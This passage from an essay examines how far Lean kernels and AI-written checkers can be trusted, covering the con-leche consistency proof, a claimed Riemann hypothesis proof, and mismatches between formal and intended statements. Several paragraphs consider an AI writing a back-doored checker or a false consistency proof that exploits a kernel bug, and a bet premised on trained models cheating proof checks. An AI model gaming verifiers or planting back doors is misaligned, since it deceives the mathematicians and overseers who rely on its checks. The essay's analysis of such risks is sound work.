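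Looking for a quicker route, Breitner asked Claude on July 30 to build a checker that justified each of its steps inside a small LCF-style system for set theory. This would have shown that each accepted proof was sound without proving anything about the checker in general. The checker handled a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He later supervised Claude as it wrote a different checker, con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche is consistent.

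On October 15, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and that a single command rechecks a project with all of them.

The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set and each object of that type to a member of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type whose objects are the statement's proofs. False has no proofs, so it corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

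This rules out the kind of programming mistakes that people found over the summer, as long as the computer runs con-leche as written. The compiler or runtime could still introduce an error. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. But con-ron is not an independent check on the algorithm, so both programs still depend on the consistency proof.

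Hales asked how anyone could know that an AI had left no flaw in a kernel it had inspected, and now an AI has written an entire kernel. By his own reasoning, it does not matter who wrote it if the proof is good. But the official kernel, which checks the proof, is itself the program in doubt. In principle, Claude could have written a checker with a back door and a false consistency proof that exploits an unknown bug in the official kernel.

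Using a kernel bug to fake the consistency proof would be much harder than the Collatz trick. The summer's searches would have to have missed the bug, and the false proof would have to get past Breitner and anyone else who studied it. Other kernels can also recheck the proof, so it would need to exploit gaps in those too. The circularity therefore weakens the guarantee but does not make it worthless. Harrison accepted a similar circularity when he used HOL Light to verify HOL Light.

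The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. This should worry Hales less, because Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable, and because Werner's translation, which Hales offers as reassurance, depends on a similar one.

A false proof that exploits a hidden flaw in the official kernel would also have to pass con-leche, but con-leche does not show that the kernel is free of such flaws. De Moura expects a more direct answer from lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel's design. In October he thought its verification would be finished within a few months.

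A large test came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude. Models from one family therefore helped to produce both the proof and con-leche, which makes the checkers with other origins especially valuable. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and that lean4lean accepted all 175,187 of its files. A newer version of con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Sutherland used that version because the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support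 one kind of definition in the proof and so gave no verdict.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had all accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Checking the export with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of the memory in the machine Anthropic lent Buzzard, so more people can repeat the check. De Moura warns, though, that current external checkers will not handle the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

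### A wager

The LessWrong post that discusses Kumar's motives also contains a public $256 bet between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas (not Hales), who writes and reviews Lean extensions for the Mathlib Initiative. Max is betting that within a year of the post someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two or more experienced Lean programmers.

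Max reasons that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees strong commercial pressure to train models on Lean. He is also unsure whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or discovered some when a model cheated in training. Thomas also expects AI to cheat and more soundness bugs to appear. He is betting that experts will notice quickly, because they can examine a proof in so many ways that an exploit is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz "disproof" produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean code. He worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof.

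The bet will not test the kernel's reliability alone, because Max also wins if the flaw is a subtly wrong formal statement. Someone also has to find the flaw, so if a false proof went undetected for the whole year, Thomas would presumably collect the money.

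## What the check leaves to people: the right statement, and understanding

A sound kernel guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It cannot tell whether that statement is the theorem a mathematician had in mind, and Lean's own manual tells users to keep the two questions apart. Buzzard gives an example in his November post on Xena, a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

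for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0. The statement is therefore false, because the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Lean compiles it anyway, since a false statement can still be well formed.

Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon discover the mistake, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof and only someone who reads the statement carefully will notice that it is the wrong one.

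### Buzzard's four questions

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes four questions that Buzzard wants people to ask before they believe a theorem is "checked in Lean", especially if AI wrote the code. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the work on every question except whether the statements match. For example, Comparator checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but according to Lean's manual, this is meaningful only if the trusted copy of the statement is correct.

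On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with such code, and in about 38, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard has no reason to think the other results will fail his tests, but for many of them nobody has run the tests yet.

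Even a statement of the right theorem can be hard to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a list with too many groups, because the theorem would then be weaker and still provable.

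In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much reading is left to people. They examined ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August. OpenAI's records describe the project as "agent-reviewed". The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The right expert could read one 223-line statement in an afternoon. But the statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, including a new definition of the complexity class NP, and someone has to compare each with its standard meaning.

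Kallel and El Louadi argue that no formal check can do this comparison, adapting a point the philosopher James Fetzer made about software in 1988. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a checker would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to decide whether that version was faithful. They conclude that the regress must end in human judgement. Their argument shows that a judgement is needed, but an AI that reads English could also make it, with some risk of error. Programs can provide evidence too. Trying small numbers would expose the false Fermat statement at once, and a proof that two separately written statements are equivalent would make it less likely that either contains a mistake.

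### The Kepler statement and Formal Abstracts

Hales's team dealt with this problem by making its main theorem as easy to read as possible. In symbols, its bound on the number of ball centres reads:

∀V. packing V ⟹ (∃c. ∀r. 1 ≤ r ⟹ card(V ∩ B(0, r)) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and ⟹ means "implies". B(0, r) is the ball of radius r around the origin, and card counts the points of V inside it. HOL Light users type ! for ∀ and ? for ∃.

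Small changes to this formula would make it false or trivial. In a packing, distinct points must be at least 2 apart. Without "distinct", no set containing a point would qualify, because every point is at distance 0 from itself, and the theorem would cover only the empty set. Without the condition 1 ≤ r, the statement would be false, because if a packing has a point at the origin, a tiny ball around it contains one point while the bound is close to zero. If "∀r" came before "∃c", the statement would be trivial, because one could choose a large enough c for each r. The kernel would also accept a proof of the trivial version.

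Hales says the team was careful not to mention measure, the general theory of volume. The formula only counts points, so a reader does not have to check a formal definition of volume. He adds that a cubical container would have removed even π, since the main term for a cube with side s would be s³/(4√2).

Kallel and El Louadi object that the constant c may depend on the packing. They think the intended theorem needs one constant for all packings. But Kepler's claim is about the density of each packing, so a separate constant for each is enough to establish it. A single constant would be a stronger result. Hales says one exists, and an informal calculation by Nadja Scharf gives the value 24,373.

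In slides published by ICMS, a mathematics research centre in Edinburgh, Hales proposed to extend this kind of precision to the whole literature. His "formal abstracts" would state the main theorems of every published paper in a formal language. They would not include proofs, because formalizing them all was unrealistic at the time.

Nothing on that scale exists yet. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository collects formal statements of unsolved problems. Buzzard reports that a proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary definitions. Hales had hoped that statements would be an easy substitute for proofs, but in areas like this one the statement is itself a large project.

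AI has since led to more ambitious plans. The Mathematics Autoformalization Project, launched in September 2026, aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathize with that goal but fear that pursuing it hastily would cause lasting damage.

Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks, which Hales lists among the milestones of 2026, supports their worry. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users' reactions to it. Meta's researchers had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry book, Brian Nugent found that the AI had apparently proved only results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with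 other AI systems.

### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Bastounis and colleagues argue more generally that faithful translation is uncomputable. In their example, a textbook author considers an equation in several unknowns that also contains a number n. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. No program could decide this for every equation, even if it could solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program ever stops.

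A careless translation can hide the problem. For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1.

The result rules out a translator that handles every possible text correctly, but leaves open one that translates most texts faithfully and declines the rest. In this example, the translator could refuse to use N until someone had proved that it exists. Human translators face the same limit, and the theorem does not show how often real papers contain such problems.

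The practical evidence comes from OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the written proof and the Lean proof differ. The first is a lemma that bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the data in the written proof and m + 5 in the Lean proof. The difference comes from an infinite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies k. Its terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the written proof, which is fast enough for the sum to converge. In the Lean proof they shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative. The second is a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different inequality.

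Despite these mismatches, the theorem follows from the axioms if the final statement is right and the kernel is sound, whatever the written proof contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In their simplest example, they gave ChatGPT an invalid proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

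The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it. A mathematician who cites OpenAI's lemma with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on the Lean code to support it. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

Kallel and El Louadi describe a dispute in which this distinction was overlooked. One of OpenAI's August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras built from them. A critic objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. But the formal statement includes that property, with its standard definition, so the kernel's check had already established that the groups have it, barring a soundness bug. A critic could still have questioned the statement's other definitions, which are less standard. Four weeks after publication, the dispute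 was still unresolved.

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into "scribes", who reproduce the original, and "revisionists", who rebuild it. He counts himself a revisionist and never aimed to copy the 1998 proof faithfully. He did want the new text to match the HOL Light code, and his book *Dense Sphere Packings* labels each lemma with a random seven-letter identifier that also appears in the HOL Light files. OUIJTWY, for example, marks the fact that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to π/2. The identifiers helped readers find the matching lemma, but people still had to put considerable effort into keeping the two versions consistent.

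Hales has since become interested in controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that software can translate into formal statements by fixed rules, so that an author would write one text instead of two. He says he would require this in a second formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, but Flyspeck did not have it. Controlled natural language would address the concern that Bastounis and colleagues raise about translation, since no AI would have to guess what the author meant, but the author would still have to make the right statement.

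### Software and other AI outputs

The same problem arises in practice with computer programs. zlib, a widely used format and library for compressing data, now has a version written in Lean with proofs about its behaviour. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break this version by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and in more than 105 million runs they found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability.

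The most serious bug was in Lean's runtime, where a program could access memory beyond the block set aside for it. Another bug let a malicious archive use up the computer's memory, because nobody had verified the part of the program that reads archives. Neither bug contradicts anything the developers had proved, but someone who had heard only that the program was "verified" would reasonably have expected it not to crash.

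*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends reviewing and testing specifications, including by fuzzing, because a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in them. Some specifications are easier to get right than others. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A requirement such as never reading outside the permitted memory can apply to thousands of programs, so it is worth writing carefully once. But each program needs its own specification of what it should do for its users.

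Most of what AI produces has no agreed formal statement. Nobody can state as a theorem that a medical summary leaves out nothing important or that career advice is sensible. Hales makes a similar distinction in his slides between mathematics, which a computer can represent exactly, and the external world, which it can represent only approximately. His argument therefore covers mathematics and the software properties that people can specify, which are a small part of what people ask AI to do.

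### Proof as a social process

Even the right statement, perfectly checked, would not satisfy Hales's strongest critics. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. The three argued that formal verifications of programs cannot earn the same trust because they are too long and tedious for anyone to treat in this way.

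*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this view to OpenAI's October release, with arguments about specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the problem of specification with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hole inside it gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton predict that the definitions behind interesting theorems will never settle, so that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". But Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis have both been stated formally, which shows that such definitions can settle. Formalization might have helped with Euler's formula, because no proof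 would have passed under a definition that admitted the picture frame. Still, a failed proof would not have supplied the right definition, and finding it was a large part of the mathematical achievement.

DeMillo and Lipton object that someone must check the checker, and then check that check, and so on without end. The summer's soundness bugs partly support this objection, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate it. They count the AI's own reasoning among the things a user must trust, but the purpose of a kernel is to check the proof so that the user doesn't have to trust that reasoning.

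DeMillo and Lipton's argument about utility is much harder to answer. Even if the statement is right and the kernel has no bugs, an unreadable proof shows only that the theorem is true. Mathematicians want more than that. They gave high honours to Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, although others had proved the theorem half a century earlier. A second proof would have had almost no value if mathematicians cared only about whether the theorem was true. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

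De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a traditional proof gives readers a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word, since they can in principle work through the argument themselves. They think a proof must be intelligible and shareable to do this. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, reaches a similar conclusion in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

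Friedman illustrates the alternative with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. If you try to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, you fail, and that convinces you that two is the maximum. Lean can check each step in place of a sceptic, but its result does not give a person that experience.

The contrast with ordinary mathematics is less sharp than these writers suggest. Few people who cite a very long proof have checked it, and the twelve referees of the Kepler proof tried and gave up. Relying on a kernel also differs from relying on an expert, because anyone with enough skill can read its code and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The critics are right, though, that repeating the check does not show anyone why the theorem is true.

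### What people want from a proof

Hales begins his 2026 post by saying that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", and he does not list understanding. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalizing a proof by hand is a way of understanding it. The original definitions are often too narrow, or long calculations hide the main idea, so the person must work out what the argument needs before writing any code. The finished code records that understanding in a form that others can examine.

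Peter Scholze's experience supports Nuccio to some extent. Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it. Scholze called Lean an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But according to slides from Lean, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, so formalizing a proof does not guarantee understanding even when people do the work. Nuccio's argument also applies only to formalization by hand, because nobody has to do the thinking he values when AI agents write millions of lines in a few days.

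Part of this disagreement is about facts. People can count how often formal statements fail to match the theorems they are supposed to express, and Buzzard has begun to. They can also see whether mathematicians come to understand proofs found by AI. On the day in May 2026 when OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. It is not yet clear whether anyone will do the same for the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

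The claim that unreadable proofs cannot earn belief is also empirical, and it now looks too strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof within a day, long before anyone could have understood it. DeMillo and Lipton could reply that this was also a social process, but the people who compiled the code were testing the check rather than following the argument.

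Counting errors cannot settle whether a correct argument that nobody understands deserves to be called a proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. Hales could accept that, and most of what DeMillo and Lipton write about utility, because his argument concerns only how to tell whether a result is correct.
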